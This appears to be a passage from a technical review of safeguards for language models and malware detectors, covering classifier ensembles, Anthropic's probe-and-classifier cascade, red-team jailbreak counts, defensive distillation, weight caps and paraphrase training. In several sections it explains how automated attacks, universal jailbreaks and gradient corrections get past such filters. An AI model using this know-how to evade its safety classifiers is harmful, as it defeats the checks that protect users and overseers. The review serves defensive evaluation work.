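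Filters that differ in design can still make the same errors if misleading information reaches all of them. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026) tested panels of language models that vote on whether content is unsafe. A six-member panel wrongly flagged 43% of benign items when members couldn't see each other's verdicts, and 100% when every member saw a message giving the wrong label. Misses on harmful items changed little, because the models were much easier to sway towards flagging an item than towards passing it as safe. An attacker could exploit this to block legitimate use, even without getting any harmful content through.

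Alotaibi and Ahmed offer the most direct evidence on whether language-model safeguards fail together. They tested seven safeguards on Vicuna, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and repeated the tests on Llama 2. Six of the safeguards were a guard model with 8 billion parameters, two probes, two simple checks for unusual text, and a system prompt that encourages refusal. The seventh made several slightly altered copies of a prompt and took a majority vote over the model's answers.

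Alotaibi and Ahmed ran an automated attack against each safeguard separately, using 100 harmful requests, and recorded which requests got a harmful answer. Among the six safeguards other than the guard model, the correlations between these records ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the same attack with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards exceeded this by more than the measurement error, so the correlations don't by themselves show that the safeguards share weaknesses. They found that differences in how easily the model answered each request accounted for 71% of the average correlation.

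This method compares which requests get through, not which prompts, because the attack could use a different prompt for each safeguard. In a real stack, every filter receives the same prompt, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran all seven safeguards on the same 800 attack prompts. The two text checks blocked 0 and 7 of them, and the two probes blocked 0 and 30. These four missed the same prompts mostly because they detected almost nothing at thresholds meant to flag 1% of harmless text, so the test provides little evidence about whether more sensitive versions would complement one another.

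Combining six of the safeguards, without the guard model, still helped slightly. The attack succeeded on 57% of the requests against the combination, compared with 65% against its best member. When the attack targeted each member separately, 47% of the requests got past all six. An operator who had tested the members individually would therefore have expected the combination to lower the success rate by 18 percentage points, but it fell by only 8 when the attack targeted the whole stack.

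The guard model alone reduced the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, and the full stack, which added six other safeguards, reduced it only to 2%. A different kind of automated attack succeeded 22% of the time without a safeguard and 19% of the time against the guard model. The runs against a safeguard involved more searching, so the 22% may understate this attack's success rate without one. Even so, ranking the safeguards by their results against the first attack alone would have made the guard model look far more dependable than it was.

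The full stack refused 83% of the benign prompts in the main test, compared with 8% for Vicuna alone. If it had refused only the prompts that at least one member refused on its own, the rate would have been 60%. Some safeguards changed how the model generated its answer, and together they caused refusals that none caused alone. The exact figures apply to two small, older models, but they show why an operator who tests the parts separately can misjudge both security and false alarms.

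### Anthropic's cascade and its probe

Anthropic has published more detail about its filters than most developers have. Its Constitutional Classifiers are named after a constitution, a written set of rules that describes which content is harmful and which is acceptable. Anthropic uses these rules to produce synthetic training examples for the classifiers. In the work described here, the rules concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

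The original 2025 system used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Either could block an exchange, but neither processed the prompt and answer together. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could exploit this separation and replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which needed about 50% more compute.

They used a cascade, in which a small classifier checked every exchange and passed only those it flagged as suspicious to a classifier about three times its size. The small classifier passed on roughly 10% of the traffic. Together with a newer model and more efficient software, the cascade reduced computation to less than a fifth of what the single exchange classifier needed.

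In a cascade, a classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange, and one that needs more checks only the exchanges the first flags. Unlike in a veto, the second classifier can't block an exchange that the first lets through. If two independent classifiers each missed 10% of harmful exchanges, a cascade that required both to flag an exchange would miss 19%. The first stage therefore needs a low threshold, so that it misses very little. It can raise many false alarms because each one only leads to a second check.

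The production system uses a probe as the first stage, which adds almost nothing to the cost. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a classifier adapted from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Each $z$ is a logit, a score that is 0 when a classifier rates harm and no harm as equally likely and rises as harm becomes more likely. If the final threshold were 0 and the classifier gave a score of −2, a probe score of 3 would produce a final score of 0.75, and the system would block the exchange. A probe score of 1 would produce −0.35, and the exchange would pass. A majority vote would tie whenever the two classifiers disagreed, but a weighted average can follow the more confident one.

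In the month-long trial, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. The probe sent about 5.5% of queries to the classifier, or about 110 for each one flagged.

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether the probe and classifier complemented each other, using about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, in which people try to break a system so that its developer can fix it. They set every classifier and combination to flag 0.1% of a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. This makes the comparison fairer than Li and Li's, whose detectors had different false positive rates.

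The probe alone missed about 1.4% of the attacks, nearly matching the Haiku classifier. Combining the two worked substantially better than using either alone, while adding a smaller text classifier to the Haiku classifier helped only modestly. Cunningham and colleagues also compared how the classifiers ranked the exchanges from least to most suspicious, and the probe agreed with the Haiku classifier less than the smaller text classifier did. This suggests that the probe's errors are less correlated with the Haiku classifier's, although agreement between rankings does not directly measure how often two classifiers miss the same attack.

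The weight for each combination was chosen to minimise the attack success rate on the test set, which exaggerates the gain. The exaggeration is probably small for the combination of the probe and Haiku classifier, because equal weights did almost as well. A more serious limitation is that the exchanges were fixed in advance, so the attackers had not adapted to the combination.

One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes blocked 89% of plain harmful requests but none of the prompts that the attack had adapted to it on Vicuna. Anthropic's probe is stronger in that it reads every layer of a much more capable model and was trained on far more data. But only an attack on the combined system can show whether the probe and the classifier still make different errors when someone is trying to fool both.

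### The red-team counts

Anthropic paid outsiders to attack each of the four systems, with rewards of up to $35,000. It gave them eight target questions and counted a high-risk vulnerability when one method got detailed answers to more than five. The table shows the results. Its ranges are 95% intervals for the underlying rate, calculated from the counts by assuming that vulnerabilities are rare and independent.

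| System | Model guarded | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Per 1,000 queries | 95% interval | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010–0.032 | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.001–0.032 | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003–0.021 | 27.8% |
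| Probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.028 | 3.5% |

The newest system has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability. Finding one vulnerability in 198,000 queries is consistent with a long-run average of up to about 5.6, or 0.028 per thousand queries, which is higher than the oldest system's measured rate of 0.0187. If the oldest and newest systems were equally vulnerable, a split at least this favourable to the newest would still occur about 15% of the time. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because attackers learn from their earlier queries and the events are not fully independent.

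The evidence is better that the three newer systems as a group improved on the oldest. Together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest. Chance alone would produce a difference this large in their favour about 4% of the time. But all three read the prompt and answer together, and one is a single classifier, so the improvement may have little to do with ensembles.

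Universal jailbreaks, here meaning methods that got detailed answers to all eight questions, were also rarer against newer systems. Attackers found four against the oldest system, after an average of 27 hours, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none against the two later systems. Experts outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with considerable effort and automated tools.

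The conditions also changed between campaigns. For the two later systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave attackers sample questions with marking criteria and raised the top reward. The extra help should have made vulnerabilities easier to find, so the later systems' low rates would be more impressive. The guarded models changed too, and their own refusals may have contributed to the low rates, although Cunningham and colleagues argue that the classifiers matter most. No campaign tested the production probe or the Haiku 4.5 classifier alone, so the counts cannot show how much protection came from combining them.

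## Distillation as a defence

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Hinton and colleagues proposed it to make a small model that performs nearly as well as a large one. Defensive distillation uses the same procedure to make the second model harder to fool, and both models have the same size and shape. It changes only the training, so unlike an ensemble, it does not slow the finished classifier down. Malware researchers have tested defensive distillation, but developers of safety filters usually distil a filter so that it takes less compute to run.

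### Training on a network's own probabilities

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the defence for image classifiers. It changes the softmax, the last step in the network, which turns the network's logits, its raw scores for each class, into probabilities that add up to 1. If $z_i$ is the logit for class $i$, the probability of that class is:

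$$F_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_l e^{z_l/T}}$$

The number $T$ is the temperature, which is 1 in an ordinary network. Raising it brings the probabilities closer together. For example, if a malware detector gives an app a malicious logit that is 4 higher than its benign logit, the malicious probability is 98% at a temperature of 1, 60% at 10 and 51% at 100.

The developer trains a first network at a raised temperature on hard labels, which each name a single class. The developer then runs this network on all the training data and records the probabilities it assigns to the classes, called soft labels. Next, the developer trains a second network with the same architecture on the soft labels, at the same raised temperature, then sets its temperature back to 1 and deploys it.

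Soft labels contain more information than hard ones. A badly written 7 might be labelled 60% likely to be a 7 and 40% likely to be a 1, so the second network can learn that the two digits look alike. Papernot and colleagues expected this extra information to stop the network from fitting its training data too closely.

They also argued that the defence makes a network's output less sensitive to its input. With only two classes, let $F$ be the malicious probability and $\Delta$ the gap between the malicious and benign logits. Their formula for the derivative with respect to feature $j$ then becomes:

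$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j} = \frac{1}{T}\,F(1-F)\,\frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial x_j}$$

They reasoned that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes every derivative smaller. This is true only at high enough temperatures. For a gap of 4, the factor multiplying $\partial \Delta / \partial x_j$ is 0.018 at a temperature of 1, 0.024 at 10 and 0.0025 at 100. They also expected the second network to keep its lower sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1, because its weights would not change. They offered this as an intuition that needed further analysis.

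In the first experiments on images, distillation at a temperature of 100 cut the success rate of a derivative-ranking attack from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on small colour photographs. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. In some cases, the derivatives shrank by a factor of $10^{30}$.

### Results on malware detectors

Grosse and colleagues tested distillation on DREBIN, using networks with two layers of 200 units. At best, it cut the evasion rate to 38.5%, from 64% for the undefended network trained with the same share of malware. They contrasted this with the rate of about 5% reported for images. The distilled networks also missed considerably more unaltered malware and flagged harmless apps slightly more often.

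The increase in missed malware makes the lower evasion rate harder to interpret. The rate covers only malware the network detected before the attack, so it can fall simply because a distilled network already misses the malware that is easiest to disguise.

Stokes and colleagues tested distillation on their Windows data at temperatures of 2 and 10. For the same number of feature changes, evasion was much harder at 10. Distillation ranked second of their three defences, behind voting ensembles and ahead of weight decay, which penalises large weights. Distillation was particularly helpful against attacks that removed signs of malware.

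Distillation also allowed lower false positive rates, a benefit unrelated to evasion. Stokes and colleagues wanted a rate of 0.01%, because a false alarm can lead an antivirus program to delete a critical system file. The undefended network with one hidden layer had no useful threshold below a rate of about 0.015%, while the distilled networks had several below 0.01%.

Podschwadt and Takabi also used a temperature of 10 but found no gain. On their small permissions data set, accuracy fell from 93% to 91.6%. Seven of their twelve attacks always succeeded, with or without distillation. Four of the other five succeeded more often against the distilled network. One of these four adds every feature whose derivative exceeds a cut-off, and its success rate rose from 11.7% to 100%.

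On the reduced DREBIN data, Podschwadt and Takabi's distilled network flagged every harmless app, so there was no point in testing evasion. They suggest the cause may be the feature selection, the small share of malware in the data, or both.

### How the gradient disappears

Two 2016 papers by Carlini and Wagner explained why distillation had looked so strong on images. One of them, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, began with distillation's effect on the logits. During training, the softmax divides the logits by the temperature $T$, so the network compensates by making them about $T$ times larger. At a temperature of 100, the average total size of the logits rose from 5.8 to 482. The logits stay large when the developer sets the temperature back to 1.

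If an ordinary network gives a malicious app a logit gap of 4, a network distilled at a temperature of 10 needs a gap of 40 to produce the same probability during training, because the gap is divided by the temperature. At deployment the temperature is 1 but the gap is still 40, so the factor $F(1-F)$ falls from 0.018 to about $4 \times 10^{-18}$. The gap also changes ten times as fast with each feature, but multiplying so small a factor by ten makes little difference.

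Computers often store these values as 32-bit numbers, which cannot distinguish a probability of $1 - 4 \times 10^{-18}$ from exactly 1. A program that calculates $1-F$ from the stored probability therefore gets 0, and every derivative calculated from it is also 0. At a temperature of 100, the gap would be 400 and the factor about $2 \times 10^{-174}$, which is too small for a 32-bit number to represent, so it becomes zero however the program calculates it.

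The verdict, however, depends only on whether the gap between the malware and benign logits is above or below zero. Suppose a malicious file has a gap of 4 on the ordinary network, and adding three features would lower it by 2, 1.5 and 1. If the distilled network is an exact copy with logits ten times as large, its gap starts at 40 and the same features lower it by 20, 15 and 10. Adding all three brings the gaps to −0.5 and −5, so the file evades both networks. Adding only two of them would not evade either network.

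The order of the features is also the same, because their derivatives all share the factor $F(1-F)$. An attacker who divides the logits by the temperature before applying the softmax recovers usable derivatives. In this simplified case, distillation hides the gradient but does not move the decision boundary, where the verdict changes.

Carlini and Wagner made this correction, along with some smaller changes, to the attack that distillation had defeated on the digits. The modified attack succeeded 96.4% of the time on the distilled network and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. It also succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network, although they had tuned it for distilled ones.

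They also explained why a version of the original attack that works directly on the logits had failed, even though its derivatives do not vanish. This version weights changes in the logits of all ten digits equally, including digits to which the network assigns almost no probability. Larger logits make this mistake worse. A malware detector has only two classes, so this particular problem should not arise there.

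Carlini and Wagner's second paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), introduced the three Carlini-Wagner attacks and reported that all three succeeded on every image tried against the distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner also trained digit classifiers at temperatures from 1 to 100. The older attack succeeded less often as the temperature rose, but the average distance to the misclassified images found by the new attack had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05).

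Distillation moved the decision boundary in at least one test. On colour photographs, it raised the average Euclidean distance between an original image and its misclassified version from 0.33 to 0.60. The attack had to change the photographs more, but it still succeeded every time.

Another attack on a distilled network did not use that network's gradient. It used altered images that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence, and these fooled the distilled network too. A defence that only hides a network's gradient cannot stop an attack that uses another network's gradient.

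*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also worked against the fast gradient sign method. Carlini and Wagner found that this was still true after they divided the logits by the temperature, but they could not explain why. This resistance does not make the network secure, because an attacker can choose one of the methods that do work. A 2018 survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, notes that defensive distillation can be seen as an example of gradient masking, the general name for defences that deprive an attack of useful derivatives.

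### What this means for the malware results

Grosse et al. and Stokes et al. both ranked features by derivative, and neither describes correcting for the larger logits that distillation produces. Their results may therefore overstate how much distillation helps. Stokes et al. found that distillation worked better at a temperature of 10 than at 2 and attributed this to a smoother network, but smaller derivatives could also explain it.

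An attack that does not use the detector's derivatives, such as MalGAN, can help distinguish between these explanations. In Podschwadt and Takabi's tests, MalGAN's success rate rose from 77.1% on the undefended network to 95.8% on the distilled one. The size of the increase is uncertain because the tests used only about 50 malicious apps, but there is no sign that distillation helped.

However, vanishing derivatives probably do not explain all of the improvement that Grosse and colleagues measured. Their attack stops when no missing feature has a positive derivative, so it would add no features if every derivative were zero. If all the failed attacks had stopped without adding features, the average number added could not have exceeded 7.7 (38.5% of the maximum of 20), but the reported average was about 16. If that average includes failed attacks, most of them must have continued adding features.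 The decision boundary may have moved, or the rise in missed malware may have left fewer easy targets. Testing the same networks with an attack that corrects the derivatives would help to settle this.

### A test on text classifiers

In *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples* (2019), Soll, Hinz and colleagues tested whether the defence carries over to text. They trained small networks to sort news articles into four subjects and film reviews into good and bad. Their attack inserted, replaced or deleted words, starting with those that had the largest derivatives.

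They tried temperatures of 10, 20, 30 and 40. The table compares the range of results at these temperatures with an ordinary network's results. The last row gives the share of altered texts made to fool one ordinary network that also fooled a second network, either a retrained ordinary one or a distilled one.

| Measure | News, ordinary | News, distilled | Reviews, ordinary | Reviews, distilled |
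|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered text | 75.9% | 72.8–74.4% | 88.5% | 78.0–82.5% |
| Attack success rate | 98.2% | 97.2–98.1% | 98.4% | 96.1–97.4% |
| Average number of changes | 3.5 | 3.9–4.5 | 14.8 | 17.3–19.3 |
| Success of transferred texts | 36.9% | 32.3–33.7% | 25.0% | 19.9–25.3% |

Distillation made the attack use slightly more changes but hardly ever stopped it. Distillation reduced accuracy more than it improved robustness, especially on the reviews, although the exact difference is uncertain with only 400 test reviews. Higher temperatures did not help consistently.

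The defence may have done so little because the attack uses derivatives only to choose which word to change first, and takes the replacement from a prepared list of synonyms, typing errors and words typical of one class. If the derivatives are misleading, the attack makes some useless changes but can continue to the next word, whereas the malware attack of Grosse and colleagues may stop.

These networks were much smaller than current safety filters, and the attack did not have to keep the meaning of a request to a language model intact. Even so, the results give no reason to expect defensive distillation to protect a filter.

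### Distilled safety filters

For safety filters, the usual reason for distillation is cost. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024), in *HarmAug*, wanted a filter small enough for a phone, where a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters takes up too much memory. They used Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters, to train a student with 435 million. The student's training minimised a weighted sum of two errors:

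$$(1-\lambda)\,D_{\text{KL}}(p \parallel q) + \lambda\,L(q, c)$$

Here $p$ is the teacher's probability that an exchange is harmful, $q$ is the student's, and $c$ is the label in the data. The first term measures how much the student's probabilities differ from the teacher's, and the second measures how badly the student predicts the label. Lee and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5, which gave both terms equal weight.

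With extra training examples labelled by the teacher, the student reached an average F1 score of 73.6% on four public benchmarks, compared with 70.8% for the teacher. It could outperform the teacher because it also learned from labels that did not come from the teacher. On one benchmark, running the student cost about a quarter as much as running Llama Guard 3 and used 12% as much memory.

Lee and colleagues also tried raising the teacher's temperature, but hard labels worked best, so they used those throughout. Defensive distillation uses a raised temperature and two networks of the same shape. Their filter has neither, so its results are not evidence about whether that defence works on filters.

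Cunningham and colleagues also used distillation in the ordinary sense when they developed Anthropic's probes, training a probe on soft labels from a much larger classifier adapted from Claude Sonnet 4. Training on hard labels from their synthetic data gave similar performance.

Distillation might still make a filter easier or harder to evade as a side effect, but only adaptive evaluation could show this. Lee and colleagues tested their student and its teacher on several jailbreak methods, and both detected most of them well. However, they took these methods from earlier work on attacking language models and did not design an attack against the student itself.

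The teacher and student filters both performed poorly on one known type of disguised request. Lee and colleagues then trained them further on 25 examples of it, mixed with ordinary training data. The student learned to detect most of these requests in about half the training time, while the teacher still performed poorly. A small filter may therefore be easier to update after defenders discover a new attack. But this result does not show that the filter would withstand an attacker who varied the disguise.

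In another experiment, they did optimise prompts against the student, but for high harmfulness scores. They trained a prompt generator to obtain these scores because developers use such generators to look for weaknesses in language models. The student gave the resulting exchanges an average score of 0.83, close to the teacher's 0.82. When they trained the generator against either of two older small classifiers instead, the classifier gave a score of 0.84 and Llama Guard 3 gave 0.00. The generator had found inputs that the older classifiers wrongly scored as harmful. An attacker trying to evade the student would search for harmful exchanges with low scores, and the student could be much less reliable on those.

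Close agreement between student and teacher may also help an attacker. A distilled filter imitates its teacher much as MalGAN's substitute detector imitates its target. If a company published a small student of a private filter, outsiders could calculate the student's derivatives and test whether inputs that fool it also fool the original. Before publishing the student, the company would therefore need to measure both its accuracy and how well attacks transfer from it to the teacher.

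## Regularisation and feature reduction

Regularisation adds a term to a classifier's training objective that penalises something other than mistakes, usually large weights. Developers mainly use it to stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. As a defence, like distillation, it is meant to make the output change less when the input changes, but it doesn't need a second network.

### Weight decay

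Weight decay penalises the squares of the weights. If $L$ is the ordinary loss, $w_j$ are the weights and $D$ sets the strength of the penalty, training minimises:

$$L + D \sum_j w_j^2$$

Stokes and colleagues proposed weight decay as a defence for their Windows malware detectors. They expected a network with smaller weights to compute a smoother function, so that changing a few features would affect its output less. They tried four strengths, from 0.0001 to 0.01, and stronger weight decay generally lowered the share of unaltered malware that the networks caught.

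The weakest of the four penalties gave the best protection, but networks trained with it were still easier to evade than networks with no defence. Deeper networks were harder to evade than shallow ones, with or without weight decay. The abstract lists weight decay among the defences that reduced evasion, but the paper's results and conclusion contradict this.

How hard a detector is to evade depends on the size of its weights relative to the margin, the distance between the score and the threshold. Small weights alone do not make evasion hard, because halving both the weights and the threshold of a linear detector leaves every verdict the same, and an attacker still has to change the same features.

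The design of these networks may also have weakened the defence. A fixed random matrix mixed the 50,000 features into 4,000 inputs before the first trained layer. Weight decay shrank the weights on those mixtures, so it only indirectly limited the influence of any single original feature.

### Why the largest weight matters

Suppose a linear detector flags any score above 0, and a malicious vector scores 2. If the vector lacks a feature with a weight of −2, the attacker can add that one feature to lower the score to 0, and the malware passes. If the detector instead spreads that weight evenly over ten features, at −0.2 each, the attacker has to add all ten.

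Weight decay favours spreading the weight in this example, because the squared weights add up to 4 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. But it can also leave a large weight in place. The squares of one weight of −2 and 99 weights of −0.1 add up to 4.99, while those of 100 weights of −0.3 add up to 9. Weight decay therefore penalises the first set less, even though an attacker can beat it with one added feature and would need seven to beat the second.

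Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, derived a limit on what an attacker can do to a linear detector. If the attacker changes $K$ binary features, the score falls by at most $K$ times the largest weight:

$$f(x) - f(x') \le K \max_j |w_j|$$

Lowering the largest weight raises the minimum number of changes needed to cross a given margin. Capping every weight during training produced Sec-SVM, the hardened version of DREBIN that Pierazzi and colleagues later attacked. A stricter constraint would forbid negative weights, so that adding features could never lower the score.

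The ordinary DREBIN detector is a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose training already penalises squared weights. Some white-box attacks still evaded it with a single change. Demontis and colleagues compared it with Sec-SVM on the 10,000 most informative features, setting each detector to flag 1% of harmless apps and averaging the results over ten random splits of the apps. Changing two features reduced the ordinary detector's detection rate to 60%, while reducing Sec-SVM's to 60% took 15 changes. The largest weight was about 2.5 in the ordinary detector and 0.5 in Sec-SVM. Sec-SVM caught only slightly less unaltered malware than the ordinary detector.

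They also tested an older way of spreading weight across features, which averages the scores of 50 linear detectors, each trained on 80% of the training apps and half of the features. The average of several linear detectors is also a linear detector, so this ensemble takes no more computation to run than one of its members. The ensemble's largest weight was about 1. It caught over 96% of unaltered malware, more than either of the others, but lost accuracy faster than Sec-SVM under attack.

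A result by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor from 2009 explains why the form of the penalty matters. They showed that training a support vector machine with a penalty on its weights is equivalent to training it without one on inputs that an adversary has disturbed. The penalty determines what kind of disturbance the detector is prepared for. Let $\delta$ be the change to the input. The largest possible fall in a linear score is:

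$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon} |w \cdot \delta| = \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_2 \quad \text{and} \quad \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_1 \le k} |w \cdot \delta| = k \max_j |w_j|$$

The left-hand case limits the Euclidean size of the change, so an attacker can add a little noise to every feature, and the damage depends on the sum of the squared weights. The right-hand case limits the total change, as a perturbation budget of $k$ features does, and the damage depends only on the largest weight. Weight decay therefore makes a detector more robust to slight noise on every feature, which is useful for images, but malware attacks change a few features completely.

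Capping the weights forces an attacker to make more changes, but enough changes still defeat it, as Sec-SVM's low detection rate on altered vectors in the 2025 competition shows. Demontis and colleagues found that after enough changes, malicious vectors become almost identical to benign ones. No method of choosing weights can then separate them, and only features that are harder to change would help. Pierazzi and colleagues found that the protection is also weaker for real apps.

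### Removing features

Demontis and colleagues describe a trade-off between security and sparsity. A detector that relies on a few features is compact, but an attacker can defeat it by changing those few. A robust detector needs many features, including redundant ones.

Grosse and colleagues had hoped that using fewer features would make evasion harder, because a network with a smaller input might be less sensitive and the attacker would have fewer features to add. They retrained their DREBIN networks on reduced feature lists and repeated the attack, which had evaded the original networks about 62% of the time.

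The worst reduction kept only the 233,727 features from the manifest, and the evasion rate rose to as much as 99%. This detector used only features the attacker could add and none of the evidence in the code. Dropping the largest groups of features, or features that appear in very few apps, also tended to make evasion easier. The evasion rate fell by about 8 percentage points in one case, but other networks trained on the same reduced feature list did not show this improvement consistently.

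They then selected features by mutual information, which measures how much a feature reveals about whether an app is malicious. With up to about 1,600 of the most informative features, the attack succeeded at least 70% of the time and needed an average of 12.5 additions instead of about 15. With around 1,700 features, the evasion rate fell to roughly 60%, close to the original rate, but it varied greatly between similar networks.

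They attribute this to each remaining feature having more influence on the verdict. To test whether equal influence would help, they trained networks on the least informative features, which are numerous and about equally important. Those networks did worse, with an average evasion rate of 82%. Equal influence probably helps little if the features are so uninformative that malware scores barely above the threshold. In the toy detector, ten weights of −0.2 help only because the margin is 2. With a margin of 0.2, adding one feature would be enough to evade it.

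Podschwadt and Takabi suggested the opposite, that feature selection had made their DREBIN network harder to evade. However, memory problems prevented them from training a network on the full feature list for comparison. They also used a different network and selection rule, so their result does not show that removing features helped.

### Hiding features at random

Podschwadt and Takabi also tested random feature nullification, a defence by Wang and colleagues that sets randomly chosen features to 0 during training and classification. The attacker does not know which features will be set to 0, so the derivatives are harder to calculate.

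Randomly hiding each feature with probability $p$ multiplies a linear detector's average score by $(1-p)$. This adds noise but keeps the average on the same side of a threshold of 0, so an attack that makes the score clearly negative will still usually succeed. An attacker who can resubmit a file also gets another chance to evade detection, because each submission gets a new random selection of features.

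On the small permissions data set, the defence reduced the success rate of repeated gradient sign steps from 100% to 13.7% with deterministic rounding and 9.8% with randomised rounding. Additions ranked by derivative still succeeded every time, and MalGAN's success rate rose from 77.1% to 100%. The defended network also missed 85.6% of unaltered malware, so it is useless as a detector.

Even the apparent successes are hard to interpret. The reported rates include malware that the network missed before any alteration, yet only 3.9% of the malware evaded detection after random permissions were added. It is implausible that these additions made malware so much easier to detect. Podschwadt and Takabi note that results varied a lot because of the randomness, and the test set was small.

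### Small steps in embedding space

For text, the closest equivalent of weight decay would be a smoothness penalty, which trains a filter to give nearly the same score when its input embeddings change slightly. No published work appears to have tested such a penalty on a safety filter against an attacker.

*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026), which studies other classifiers, gives a reason for caution. When training pushes a classifier's derivatives to zero, the classifier becomes insensitive to small changes in its input but also less accurate. Near a given input, its scores are a matrix of derivatives times the input, plus an offset. If the derivatives are all zero, only the offset can separate the classes. The gap between two class scores is then at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the length of the offset vector, and weight decay shrinks that vector.

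A more basic problem is that a small step in embedding space usually does not correspond to any change in wording, because tokens occupy separate points in that space. Suppose the nearest tokens are 1 apart, and the penalty keeps a filter's score almost constant within 0.1 of each training text. No other text lies within that distance, so the penalty does not directly protect against any rewording. Replacing ten tokens moves the input by at least $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, even if the new sentence means the same.

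A tiny change in wording can also be a large step for the model, as the typo "loral" was for the news classifier that Ebrahimi and colleagues tested. Steps between tokens can leave the region covered by the model's training. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) adjusts embeddings directly to make a model's answers safer, and has to keep each embedding close to its original direction so that it stays within that region.

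In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a linear toxicity classifier on embeddings of 10,000 online comments, with a penalty on squared weights. They then left the text unchanged but added random noise to the embeddings, to imitate an update to the language model that produces them. With noise of 0.02 per coordinate, the probability that the classifier ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one fell from 85% to 50%, no better than chance.

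The paper's figure of about 1 degree for this shift appears to be wrong. The noise added to an embedding of length 1 with 896 coordinates would have a total length of about 0.6, which would turn the embedding by roughly 31 degrees. The experiment shows that a squared-weight penalty did not protect against large random shifts, but not how the classifier would handle a reworded comment.

### Training a filter to score paraphrases alike

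Developers can avoid the problem by defining a small change as one that preserves meaning, instead of measuring its distance. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) trained filters to give the same score to different wordings of the same answer. Before this training, one filter gave a polite refusal a 98% probability of being safe, but gave only 41% to another refusal that mentioned "unsafe conversations".

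Their method uses a small language model to paraphrase each answer, and the same model to discard versions whose meaning has changed. The filter scores the rest. If $p_i$ is the safety probability for paraphrase $i$ and $\hat{p}$ is a common target for the whole set, training minimises:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat{p}|$$

This requires no human labels, but the choice of target matters because a filter that rates everything as safe is perfectly consistent. When Pinneri and Louizos used the mean score as the target, the filters became very consistent partly by rating more answers as safe, and their accuracy fell. The researchers therefore based the target on how the scores are distributed. If a few paraphrases score as much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, which falls within the less safe majority. If a few score as much less safe, the target is the 75th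 percentile, and otherwise it is the 40th.

The test covered six open filters from Meta, IBM and Google. An answer counts as flipped if at least one paraphrase changes the filter's verdict. The table gives the average flip rate and the accuracy on a separate set of human-labelled answers, before and after training.

| Filter | Flips before | Flips after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
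| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 44.5% | 24.7% | 72.5% | 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 50.9% | 18.2% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 27.9% | 9.1% | 80.8% | 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 28.4% | 15.2% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 29.8% | 15.7% | 47.7% | 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 35.0% | 6.5% | 48.0% | 49.1% |

Flips fell by about 58% on average. The smaller ShieldGemma improved the most in consistency, but it still misclassified more than half of the labelled answers.

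Each flip rate averages the rates for three groups of answers, those the filter rated as confidently unsafe, ambiguous and confidently safe, with equal weight for each group regardless of size. For the larger Llama Guard, these rates were 50%, 83% and 0.25% before training. The 50% matters most for evasion, because half of the answers the filter confidently rated as unsafe had at least one paraphrase that passed.

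Training also changes which answers belong to each group. Pinneri and Louizos show the effect of such regrouping with temperature scaling, which divides a filter's logits by a constant and so cannot change any verdict at a threshold of one half. It still cut ShieldGemma's flip rate among ambiguous answers from 50% to 3%, only because it changed which answers counted as ambiguous. Some of the 58% reduction may also come from regrouping.

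Some flips may also have been correct because the paraphrase had changed the meaning. On a standard set of sentence pairs, human raters judged only 64% of the pairs that the paraphrase checker accepted to be close in meaning. Requiring very high confidence from the checker raised this to 92% but kept few pairs.

Pinneri and Louizos then tried styles absent from training, such as legal language and pirate talk. Flips among answers confidently rated unsafe fell for all six filters, including from 58% to 37% for the larger Llama Guard. Flips among answers confidently rated safe rose for three of the six, so harmless text in an unusual style could cause more false alarms.

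None of these tests involved an adversary. Pinneri and Louizos state that they address natural variation, not attacks, and they reworded only the model's answers, which a user controls indirectly. An attacker would look for wording that the trained filter still gets wrong, and a low flip rate on ordinary paraphrases doesn't show how hard such wording is to find.

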